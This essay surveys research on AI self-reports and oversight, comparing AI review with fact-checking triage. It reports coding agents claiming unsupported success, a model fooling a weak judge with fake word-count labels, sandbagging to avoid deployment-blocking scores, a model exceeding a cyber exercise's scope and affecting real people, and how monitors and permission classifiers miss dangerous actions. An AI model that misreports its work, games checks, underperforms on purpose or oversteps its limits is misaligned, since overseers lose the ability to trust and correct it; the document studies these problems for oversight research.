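An AI system's reports of what it did are the easiest to check, because coding agents usually leave a record of every command. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with the records of the work. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support, and 57 contained three or more.

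Such claims often accompany real work. Yang and colleagues also collected 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. A reviewer who only looked in the log for a passed test or a health check would have accepted both reports.

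Logs don't always show whether a claim about conduct is true. Yang and colleagues could not classify another 56 challenged claims because the records didn't establish what state the work had been in.

Other experiments have found lower rates of false reporting. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, had coding agents build other agents, and found that in 9 of 61 final reports the agent claimed a success that the records contradicted. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test in which 14 agent set-ups worked on small programs, each with a tempting shortcut that would look like a finished job. Each set-up had 12 runs, and most had none in which the agent took the shortcut and reported the job as done. The studies differed in their agents, their tasks and what they counted as a false report. Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported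 claim, even a wrong total in a to-do list.

A model may also describe how it generally behaves, which no single log can confirm. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did. When the researchers asked models directly about themselves, the correlation was +0.04, almost no relationship, and the models understated their harmful behaviour. Asking how AI assistants in general would behave gave a correlation of +0.16. The models' limited success therefore seems to have come from knowledge of AI assistants as a group.

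### Reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this text in the same way as the answer, so it is not a log of the model's processing, although it looks like one. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if the written steps correspond to the process that produced the answer.

One way to test whether a model relies on its written reasoning is to tamper with that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into the reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after someone has broken a crucial step, it probably wasn't relying on that step. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes two other tests, asking for the answer without any reasoning and replacing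 the reasoning with meaningless filler. Lanham and colleagues found that models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. They also found that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

Those models predate reasoning models, which developers train specifically to reason at length. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a cue in multiple-choice questions and checked whether models influenced by the cue mentioned it. Three reasoning models mentioned it much more reliably than ordinary models did. But the tasks were artificial, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) still found some unfaithful reasoning in such models. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time.

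Researchers can also infer a model's reasons from its choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained a model to make decisions, used many of those decisions to calculate how much weight it gave each consideration, and compared the result with the model's own description. Late in training, the model scored 0.92 for its decisions and 0.83 for the faithfulness of its description, although nobody had trained it to describe itself. The description became accurate much later than the decisions did.

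People's accounts of their reasons can be wrong too. The fact-checkers Liu and colleagues watched had rated public interest as important, then gave it little weight when they chose claims. A mismatch between a model's account of its reasons and its behavior therefore isn't necessarily evidence of concealment.

A reviewer can try a small version of these experiments on a single decision. If an agent says it chose a supplier on price, the reviewer can raise that supplier's price and run the task again. If the agent still chooses it, price was probably not the main reason. This test won't reveal factors the agent left out, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research showing that models can appear faithful while omitting key factors.

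### Confidence

A reviewer can check whether a single answer is correct, but needs many answers to check whether the model's confidence is justified. If a model says it is 90% sure of each of 200 answers and 180 are correct, its confidence is well calibrated. If only 120 are correct, it is overconfident.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. The model was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made up facts slightly more often. Users therefore can't assume that a more accurate model is better at judging when it might be wrong.

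Training can encourage overconfidence. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing never scores worse than answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

Well-calibrated confidence would be valuable for triage, because it would give reviewers an estimate of p, the chance of a fault, before they opened a case. But someone would first have to measure how well calibrated the system is on similar tasks.

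### Inner states

A statement about an inner state may refer to something in the model's computation or to something it feels. Researchers can at least test claims about the computation.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested at Anthropic whether Claude models could detect concepts planted in their activations, the numbers a model's network computes as it processes text. Lindsey recorded a model's activations in response to a prompt about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern specific to dust. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to say yes, identify the concept, and report the injection before writing the word.

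Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models claimed to notice one. These results are good evidence that some reports depend on the internal state they describe, though most trials failed and the models are now more than a year old. The results also support only part of what the model wrote, because Opus 4.1 often added details that Lindsey could not verify, such as how unnatural the thought seemed.

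Later work suggests that the ability may be narrow. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a model nine sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them and asked which it was. The fully trained base model was right 89.6% of the time in the best set-up, but its score fell to 37.7% when the disturbance was in a later layer. Chance was 11.1%. A simple statistical classifier that read the activations scored 99.1%, and it scored 37.2% even on an untrained network. Since the disturbance leaves an obvious trace, a model could find it without much access to the rest of its computation.

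A model's report about itself can also be accurate but based on something other than the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that ordinary training taught models to use signals that were merely correlated with the state they were reporting. Training them on states that the researchers had altered reduced the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an overview of this research and reports mixed evidence that models have privileged access to their own states.

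Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that a model feels anything. Anthropic nevertheless interviews its models about their circumstances and publishes the results. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Claude Mythos Preview rated its situation as mildly negative 43.2% of the time, neutral 20.9% and mildly positive 33.8%. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 was mildly positive about its situation, and its most frequent concern was the integrity of its own self-reports. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi notes that the model called these reports unreliable 97% of the time. That assessment is also a self-report, and training may have produced it.

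### Confessions and what they miss

A self-report can also help reviewers decide what else to check, most clearly when the system admits a fault. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to make more of these admissions. After its answer, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model can be rewarded for admitting that it cheated and still keep any reward it got by cheating.

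Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model didn't misbehave, so the share of faults that went unconfessed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about one in eleven if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and almost half if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

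In another experiment, OpenAI used a weak model to judge both answers and confessions. One task was to write a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model being trained learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled the judge. Yet its confessions grew more accurate during training, until they disclosed nearly all such failures.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model that cheats on a task may still confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so it learns to fake. A lie in its confession may also have a 50% chance of success, but the truth is easy to demonstrate because the model can point to the trick it used. Honesty is then the better strategy as long as the judge accepts a true confession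 more than half the time.

AI systems' confessions have been compared to an anonymous tip line. Fact-checkers use tips from the public to decide where to look, but don't publish them as verdicts, so they lose little if a tip is wrong. Reviewers should treat an AI system's admissions the same way. In Wang and colleagues' study, the records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. But some models confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Reviewers should therefore measure how often a system's admissions are correct before giving them priority.

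A report that mentions no faults is more like a politician's account of their own record. It may well be true, but its author chose what to include. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 tasks contain a fault and the system reports 80 of them. It also wrongly reports a fault in 45 of the 900 sound tasks. Reviewers who check all 125 tasks with a reported fault will find a real one in 64% of them. Only 20 of the other 875 tasks, or 2.3%, contain a fault, so a report that mentions none looks reassuring.

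But those 20 faults aren't a random sample of the 100. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't detected its mistake. In those cases, the confusion that caused the fault also kept the model from reporting it. A model that had learned to conceal a certain kind of fault would also fail to report it, and a model may confess more readily when its situation looks like a test than in ordinary use. The lack of a confession is therefore least reliable as evidence about the faults that reviewers most need to find themselves.

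Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer honestly about the faults it is asked about but never mention one that nobody thought to include. They found that training seemed to make confessions worse in a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid a score that would stop its deployment.

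Developers are trying other ways to get admissions from models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the "honest" personality in a small set of extra weights, which are switched off while the model does its main work, so honesty training can't make it worse at that work. It also describes earlier research in which models trained to admit factual mistakes became more likely to admit hidden objectives.

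Reviewers can also ask for better evidence in reports that claim success. FactCheck.org puts the burden of proof on the speaker, and Yang and colleagues recommend much the same for coding agents. When an agent claims that a program works, it should name the version it tested, the test conditions and the record that supports the claim, and list what it hasn't checked.

### Reports that nobody can verify

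Fact-checkers would decline to check any report of distress from an AI system, because no evidence can settle whether it is true. This rule saves time, but it would also exclude any reports that were true and important.

The case for ignoring what AI systems say about themselves rests partly on how they learn to say it. Models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, and developers then shape how models talk about themselves. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* argues that Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have learned to give approved answers about itself. If so, asking it a thousand times would only measure its training more precisely. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, the DeepMind co-founder Suleyman (2026) goes further and says that AI systems feel nothing. Suleyman also warns that a model trained to think it may be conscious could come to act as if it had rights, which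 would make it harder to control.

That warning is a reason to be careful about training, but a developer can record what models say without training them to say it. Suleyman's certainty that models feel nothing is also hard to justify, because without an agreed test, a denial is as hard to verify as a report of distress.

The best reason to record these reports is that researchers can learn things from a collection that they can't learn from a single report. They can compare models, rephrase the questions, or look at answers before and after a change in training. If the answers change with the wording, they are poor evidence of any lasting state. If a new model suddenly stops expressing dissatisfaction, its developer can ask whether training has only suppressed the words. The suspicion about Opus 4.7 depends on such published records.

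An AI system's expressions of distress may also affect how other systems treat it, whether or not it feels distress. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed more consideration for another AI model when that model expressed more distress. An agent that sounds upset might therefore get other agents to help it with something harmful.

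Reading the reports one at a time is much harder to justify. A reviewer can't establish whether the model is distressed or know what would relieve it, so d in the review formula is close to zero. The value of the review is therefore also close to zero, unless the harm is assumed to be large enough to outweigh everything else. Automated interviews, by contrast, take little of a reviewer's time. The fact-checkers' rule therefore seems right for individual reports of inner states but not for the whole collection.

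A reviewer may still be able to check part of a report, as fact-checkers do when they trace the photograph in a post whose main accusation they can't test. One of Mythos Preview's recurring complaints was about abusive users, and anyone with access to a conversation can see whether the user was abusive. Anthropic later added a rule to its usage policy that has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude since 12 November 2026, though only in extreme cases (Elgan, 2026, *Is AI conscious?*). Anthropic can enforce this rule by reading what the user wrote, without deciding whether Claude was distressed.

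## Automated filters and the attention of the human reviewer

Editors and AI reviewers rarely look through every case. Software usually screens the cases first and passes on a small share, so it makes most of the triage decisions. How well people spend their time depends on which cases the software passes on and how many.

### Finding, matching and ranking claims

Claim detection means picking out sentences that state a checkable and possibly important fact. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) calls ClaimBuster the first system for detecting check-worthy claims. Its developers had people label sentences from presidential debates as non-factual, factual but unimportant, or check-worthy. The program learned from these labels to classify new sentences, using cues such as their words, length and tone, and the names in them.

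Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes a larger system, which monitors newspapers, television, radio, online videos, social media and Hansard. One model, trained on 10,000 hand-labelled articles, assigns each article to one or more of 17 topics. Other models identify each claim, its type and who is making it, and score it for check-worthiness. Each morning, staff see the highest-scoring claims grouped by topic.

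In one case, the tool flagged a misreported study of prostate cancer screening to a fact-checker, who contacted the study's author. The author corrected their report and alerted a newspaper, which also published a correction. Full Fact has also begun using generative models to search transcripts for health claims. When a popular two-hour podcast spread vaccine misinformation, the software found the relevant part, so the fact-checkers didn't have to listen to the rest. Staff still judge whether the claims selected for checking are true.

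Claim matching finds repeats of claims that fact-checkers have already dealt with. Full Fact's tool turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats two sentences as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction. This method alone often confused different people or places. It might have matched a claim about unemployment in Wales with one about Scotland. Full Fact therefore added software that recognises names and parts of speech, and trained another model to estimate the probability that two sentences make the same claim.

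A match with an earlier fact-check lets fact-checkers respond at once, which they can seldom do with a new claim. Nakov and colleagues cite research showing that more than half of the spread of some viral claims happens within ten minutes of posting. But a matched claim may still need checking again, because a false statement about infection rates can become true a week later.

Software can also rank the claims that remain after filtering. Full Fact's software can score claims for potential harm with a model based on the work of Cunliffe-Jones, according to a newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network, and editors use the scores to decide what to work on first.

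### Full Fact's funnel

In February 2025, Full Fact said its tools processed about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. In an article that August for Poynter, an American journalism institute, Cunliffe-Jones and Full Fact's head of AI, Andy Dudfield, gave a figure of about 240,000 items a day and said the process discards more than 99% of them. The two figures may be counts of different things.

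Discarding 99% of 240,000 daily items leaves up to 2,400. Full Fact has 15 full-time journalists, according to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact checking with AI*. If they had to read everything left, each would have up to 160 items a day on top of their main job, writing articles of about a thousand words. The work doesn't all fall on Full Fact, because more than 40 organisations in 30 countries use the tools. But removing 99% of the items isn't enough by itself, because what a busy editor sees still depends on the order of the remaining 1%.

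### Whether editors find the software useful

An editor at *The Washington Post* told Juneja and Mitra that automated alerts had helped the newspaper find something to check "maybe 10 times in the last few years" and had become less useful lately. The alerts came from Tech & Check, a project of the Duke Reporters' Lab that used ClaimBuster.

This is one editor's estimate, from an interview in 2020 or 2021, and the software was much simpler than today's. The alerts may also have been accurate but redundant, because a newspaper that follows national politicians closely will already know about most of their important claims. Precision is therefore a poor measure of a filter's usefulness to a well-informed newsroom. A better measure would be the number of claims that staff checked only because of an alert.

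The fact-checkers in the study by Liu and colleagues relied on software much more. Of the 16, two said that almost all the claims they checked came from monitoring tools, eight said 60% to 90% did, and six said 40% to 60%. Liu and colleagues deliberately recruited people with experience of such tools, so these shares are probably higher than in the profession as a whole.

Their prototype shows how an editor can control a ranking. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier for each of the four qualities on the tool's sliders, such as verifiability and likely harm, using a collection of 4,542 tweets about COVID-19. The classifiers were right about 70% to 75% of the time. Each slider set a weight between 0 and 1, and the tool multiplied each predicted probability by its weight, squared the result and added the squares together:

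score = (w₁p₁)² + (w₂p₂)² + …

Suppose one tweet has a 90% chance of being verifiable and a 30% chance of being harmful, while another has chances of 60% and 80%. If a fact-checker gives verifiability a weight of 1 and harm a weight of 0.5, the first tweet ranks higher, with a score of 0.83 against 0.52. If the fact-checker swaps the weights, the second tweet leads by 0.73 to 0.29. Squaring each weighted probability makes the ranking respond more strongly to the weights when the classifier gives a quality a high probability.

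Liu and colleagues first built the tool to hide every claim that a classifier rejected, then changed it to rank all the claims instead. This was sensible because the classifiers are wrong more than a quarter of the time, and a patient fact-checker might still find a claim that was wrongly ranked low.

Fact-checkers could also describe a new filter in ordinary language, and a language model would apply it. One fact-checker wanted to find claims in "loaded language" that could spread fear, because this suggested the claims might reach many people. Another wanted claims that opponents of vaccination had made about deaths, which a keyword search would have mixed up with reports of deaths from COVID-19. Several participants said writing good descriptions took practice.

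Such control also addresses a complaint about Meta's tool for its fact-checking partners. Fact-checkers could see that the tool combined users' reports with measures of popularity, but not how, so they found it hard to trust its ranking of claims. An editor who doesn't know how claims are ranked also can't tell which kinds the software tends to put last.

### Why past choices make poor training labels

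Nakov and colleagues warn against using fact-checkers' past choices to teach software which claims are check-worthy, because fact-checkers lack the time to check many claims that deserve it. A record of what they checked reflects their staffing, deadlines and what other organisations had already covered, as well as their judgement.

Suppose that 300 out of 10,000 sentences in a set of debates are check-worthy, but fact-checkers only have time to check 60 of them. Labeling the other 9,940 sentences "not check-worthy" gives the software 240 wrong examples. It also makes the test results misleading. A perfect program would select all 300 check-worthy sentences, but its measured precision would be 20% because only 60 of them are labeled check-worthy. A worse program that copied the fact-checkers' habits would score higher.

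One remedy is positive-unlabelled learning. The developer treats the checked claims as examples worth checking and the rest as a mixture, rather than assuming that none of the rest were worth checking. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that this approach improved the detection of Twitter rumours and of Wikipedia sentences that need a citation. It didn't help with political speeches, where the labels seemed much more subjective. The method accounts for missing labels but doesn't resolve disagreement about which claims deserve a check.

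Researchers have compared detection systems at CheckThat!, an annual competition. Check-worthiness was the only task included in every edition up to 2024, according to the *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab* (2024). The *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab* (2025) and *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) do not list it among those years' tasks, so the competition's latest results for check-worthiness are from 2024.

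The competition scores systems by F1, which is high only if both precision and the share of check-worthy claims found are high. *IAI Group at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that the best Arabic entry, whose team translated the text into English before classifying it, scored only 0.569. The same team's English entry scored 0.753 and came ninth. *FactFinders at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports an F1 of about 0.82 for a version of Llama 2, which had a precision of 80% and missed 16% of check-worthy claims.

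Those models are now several generations old, but newer and larger ones haven't always done better at this task. In *MultiCW*, Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026) compared three fairly small models they had trained on labelled claims with 15 large language models given instructions but no examples. The small models consistently did better. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) describes the same pattern at CheckThat!, though it also cites a 2024 study in which language models with good instructions matched trained models on most datasets.

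The trained models may succeed partly by learning the habits of whoever labeled the data. In Hyben and colleagues' collection of 123,722 texts, every claim from a fact-checking article counts as check-worthy "by definition". The formal texts labeled not check-worthy are Wikipedia sentences, which are treated as common knowledge. A model could therefore do well on the formal texts by learning to tell an encyclopedia from a fact-check. About half the texts in the collection are check-worthy, but check-worthy claims are rare in a day's news, so a filter that is precise on this test could still produce mostly false alarms in a newsroom.

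### OpenAI's monitor

AI companies use filters to find misconduct by their own systems. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each agent's full record, including its written reasoning. The more serious cases were supposed to reach a person within 30 minutes.

According to IT Brief UK, no conversation in real use reached the highest alert level, which is for rarer and more serious problems such as coherent scheming. OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams received the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of trajectories, an average of about seven a day over the five months. A small team can read that many cases properly, which is the main advantage of filtering so heavily.

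OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through internal channels, as well as some they hadn't. This is reassuring, but it is a weak test, because employees report what they happen to notice, and an agent's most obvious misbehaviour is probably also the easiest for a monitor to recognise. The comparison can't show how well the monitor would catch an agent that was trying to avoid detection.

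OpenAI staff have answered that an agent would first have to plan its evasion, and that the monitor would probably detect the plan because models seem to have little control over what they write in their reasoning. This is a fair point about the models of early 2026, but it holds only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the agent is doing. The staff also said that testing the monitor against deliberate evasion is a high priority.

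Another objection is that a company can't safely use a model to watch copies of itself, since a model with hidden aims might not report copies that share them. OpenAI has several monitors, including older models, read each trajectory. This helps if the monitors fail in different ways, but a second reading adds little if they share a weakness because the same company trained them on similar material.

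### How Claude Code filters commands

OpenAI's monitor reviews what has already happened, while the automated check in Claude Code runs before a command is executed. Anthropic layered the check so that the slower and more expensive steps handle fewer actions. Actions that only read or search files are allowed automatically, as are edits inside the project's folder, which the user can inspect later. A classifier checks the rest, including commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder.

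The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the second stage considers the same action again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond what the user wanted:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
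| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the number of dangerous actions that get through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Even so few false alarms can outnumber the real ones. If ten in 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would block about eight of them and 40 harmless ones, a precision of 17%. A person who had to examine every block would spend five out of six reviews on harmless actions. Users can tolerate the false alarms because the agent normally responds to a block by looking for a safer way to do the task. The program involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

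The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to a program) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The hard part was judging whether the action fitted the request. The software practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues also considered this fit.

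The 52 cases, like a list of claims that fact-checkers have checked, include only what someone noticed. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier's miss rate for dangerous actions that nobody noticed could therefore be higher or lower than 17%.

### People and a classifier judge the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger comparison between the classifier and people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt would not run the dangerous command.

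The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one caught a command that the other allowed, from which the remaining numbers follow:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

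Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, about 5%, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and suggests that the commands that got past the classifier also tended to look harmless to people.

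Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Habit may explain the drop better than fatigue, since people who see 50 harmless prompts in a row come to expect harmless prompts. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

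Real users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone doesn't prove they are careless. If only one command in 500 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. The planted commands are much better evidence of carelessness, because approving them was always a mistake.

Many users have also stopped reviewing most commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without an automated filter, these users' commands would often run unreviewed.

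The study has several limits. The testers weren't protecting their own work, and a developer whose company could lose its data might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more alert than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether a few people are reliably good at spotting them. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and the results may differ for subtler ones.

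Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and had a commercial reason to want people to stop approving every step. It says customers on its team and enterprise plans who use the automated check submit about 25% more code changes. None of this is likely to fully explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but outsiders would need to repeat the study with their own commands before anyone relied on the exact figures.

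Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. "Serious" meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. However, users chose which mode to use, and may have used the two for different work.

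Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is reasonable if reviewers treat each such change as a separate decision and take time over it, but the review would achieve little if they had already answered 50 other approval prompts that afternoon and the change appeared as just the next one.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan sets out what the agent intends to do before it starts, so the user can compare it with the goal. Users may reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. But they reject plans often enough that they are evidently reading them, and it is hard to conclude the same about permission requests, since they approve almost all of those.

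Approving a plan doesn't replace checking the agent's actions, because the agent may depart from the plan or the plan may leave out a dangerous detail. People are suited to judging whether a plan serves its purpose. Software is better suited to comparing hundreds of commands with the plan and the user's instructions, because a person may lose concentration.

Reducing the number of prompts won't be enough, because testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did much better, even those who saw only a short description of each request. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but a likely reason is that half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were unsafe, and they soon learned to expect this.

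If so, a filter can improve human review by removing harmless cases. This raises the share of harmful ones among those that remain and gives reviewers a reason to stay attentive, a benefit that the filter's miss rate doesn't measure. A filter with a precision of 17% would do this only partly, and reviewers might come to assume that each alert was a false alarm. Ranking the alerts would help, as would showing the reviewer the user's instructions, what the action would change and why the filter flagged it.

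The filter's reason may also bias reviewers, since someone who reads it first may simply agree with it. To test for this, a team could have some reviewers judge a case before they see the reason, then compare their decisions with those of reviewers who saw it from the start.

A company that wants to train a better filter should also be careful about using people's approvals as labels. In Anthropic's study, 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have been labeled "approved". A classifier trained on those decisions would learn to let most dangerous commands through, much as claim-detection software can learn to ignore claims that fact-checkers had no time to check.

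When software makes the first selection, the main unknown is which cases it wrongly discards. If the filter misses 17% of dangerous actions, reviewers who examine only the actions it flags can't bring the overall miss rate below 17%, even if they make no mistakes. Anthropic knew what its classifier had missed in the August study only because it had arranged for the commands to be there. To find misses in ordinary use, someone has to look at cases that the filter passed.

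Fact-checkers have some protection against a filter's mistakes that AI companies lack. A politician's claim is public, so if Full Fact's software discards it, a reader may send it in, a rival organisation may check it, or an editor may hear it on the radio. When a monitor passes over a trajectory inside an AI company, there is usually no audience to complain. The employee who set the task may notice that something went wrong, but if the result looks fine, probably nobody will read the trajectory.

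## Volume, and what random audits can show

Fact-checkers also face a supply of material with no fixed limit, so the volume of AI output does not rule out comparing AI review with fact-checking. One objection to the comparison is that a model can go on producing text for as long as someone pays for the computers. But Full Fact writes of an "almost unlimited number of claims", and it looks for them in places that include hours of parliamentary footage, thousands of articles a day and millions of social media posts. A team that can check only one case in a thousand already has to choose. If it can check only one in a million, it leaves more harm unreviewed, but it can still rank the cases and start at the top.

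Volume is therefore a poor reason to reject the comparison. A better reason is that a claim a fact-checker chooses may have a huge audience, while most model outputs have one reader.

### How many people a review protects

Suppose 1,000 false claims are circulating, and ten of them get half of all the views. A fact-checker who picks those ten covers half the views by checking 1% of the claims. Now suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers, each to a different person. Checking any ten of those answers covers only 1% of the views.

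These numbers are invented, and real views may be spread more evenly across claims. But the fact-checker would still have a large advantage even if the ten most-viewed claims drew only a tenth of the views.

The claims that fact-checkers choose can have large audiences. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) studied 112 Full Fact articles, published between January 2025 and March 2026, about content that AI had or might have produced. People saw that content tens of millions of times. If that means at least 20 million, the average item had at least about 180,000 views, and a reviewer would have to read that many private conversations to cover as many views. Full Fact chose the items partly for their reach, so the average can't show how unequal audiences are among claims in general.

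Many of the items were fake videos of politicians announcing policies that didn't exist. These are model outputs too, and once someone has posted one, fact-checkers can treat it like any other public claim. Only two of the 112 items featured text written by a chatbot, although millions of people use chatbots every day. We would expect this if fact-checkers mostly see the outputs that users choose to publish. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer about the dose of a medicine, only the person who asked sees it.

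Views are also an imperfect guide to harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues applied the harm model to all 112 items and judged that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm, 24 of them because too few people believed the claim.

Harm can be concentrated in a few AI outputs even when readers are spread across many. Only 0.8% of the tool calls Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible, so a reviewer who examined just those could cover far more than 0.8% of the possible damage. The volume argument is therefore weak for agents' actions. It is much stronger for chatbot answers, where many small errors reach one person each and few signs distinguish bad answers from good ones. But thousands of bad answers may come from a single fault that a developer can fix.

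### Speed, privacy and irreversible actions

A politician can give only so many interviews in a day, but a company can double the number of agents it runs by renting more computers. It still has to recruit and train each new reviewer. If output doubles every year and the review staff grows by 20% a year, a team that reads 1% of the output now will read about 0.2% in three years. Automated monitors can grow with the output, so only the human share of the review work shrinks.

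Only the user reads a chatbot's answer, so the company often has to rely on them to notice mistakes, even though they may have asked because they didn't know the answer. OpenAI has AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then consider whether the model did anything that might explain it. This should help find answers that annoyed people or wasted their time. It is less likely to find a conversation in which a chatbot wrongly told someone that a lump was harmless, because that user probably left in a better mood.

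An agent can also do damage before anyone reviews its actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, so this rate doesn't show how often the same thing would happen in ordinary use. But even the specialists running the test learned of some real effects only after they had happened.

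All three differences make it harder to stop harm by reviewing one case at a time, but they matter much less for measuring how often things go wrong. The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the total number of conversations, so 3,000 randomly chosen conversations give about as precise an estimate for ten billion conversations as for ten million.

### Why chosen cases can't give a rate

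Fact-checkers don't choose claims at random, so their tallies can't measure a speaker's honesty. Suppose one politician makes 50 false statements in every 1,000 and another makes 200. A fact-checking site picks the 20 most doubtful statements by each politician and finds 15 of each false. Its tally is 75% false for both, although the second politician makes false statements four times as often.

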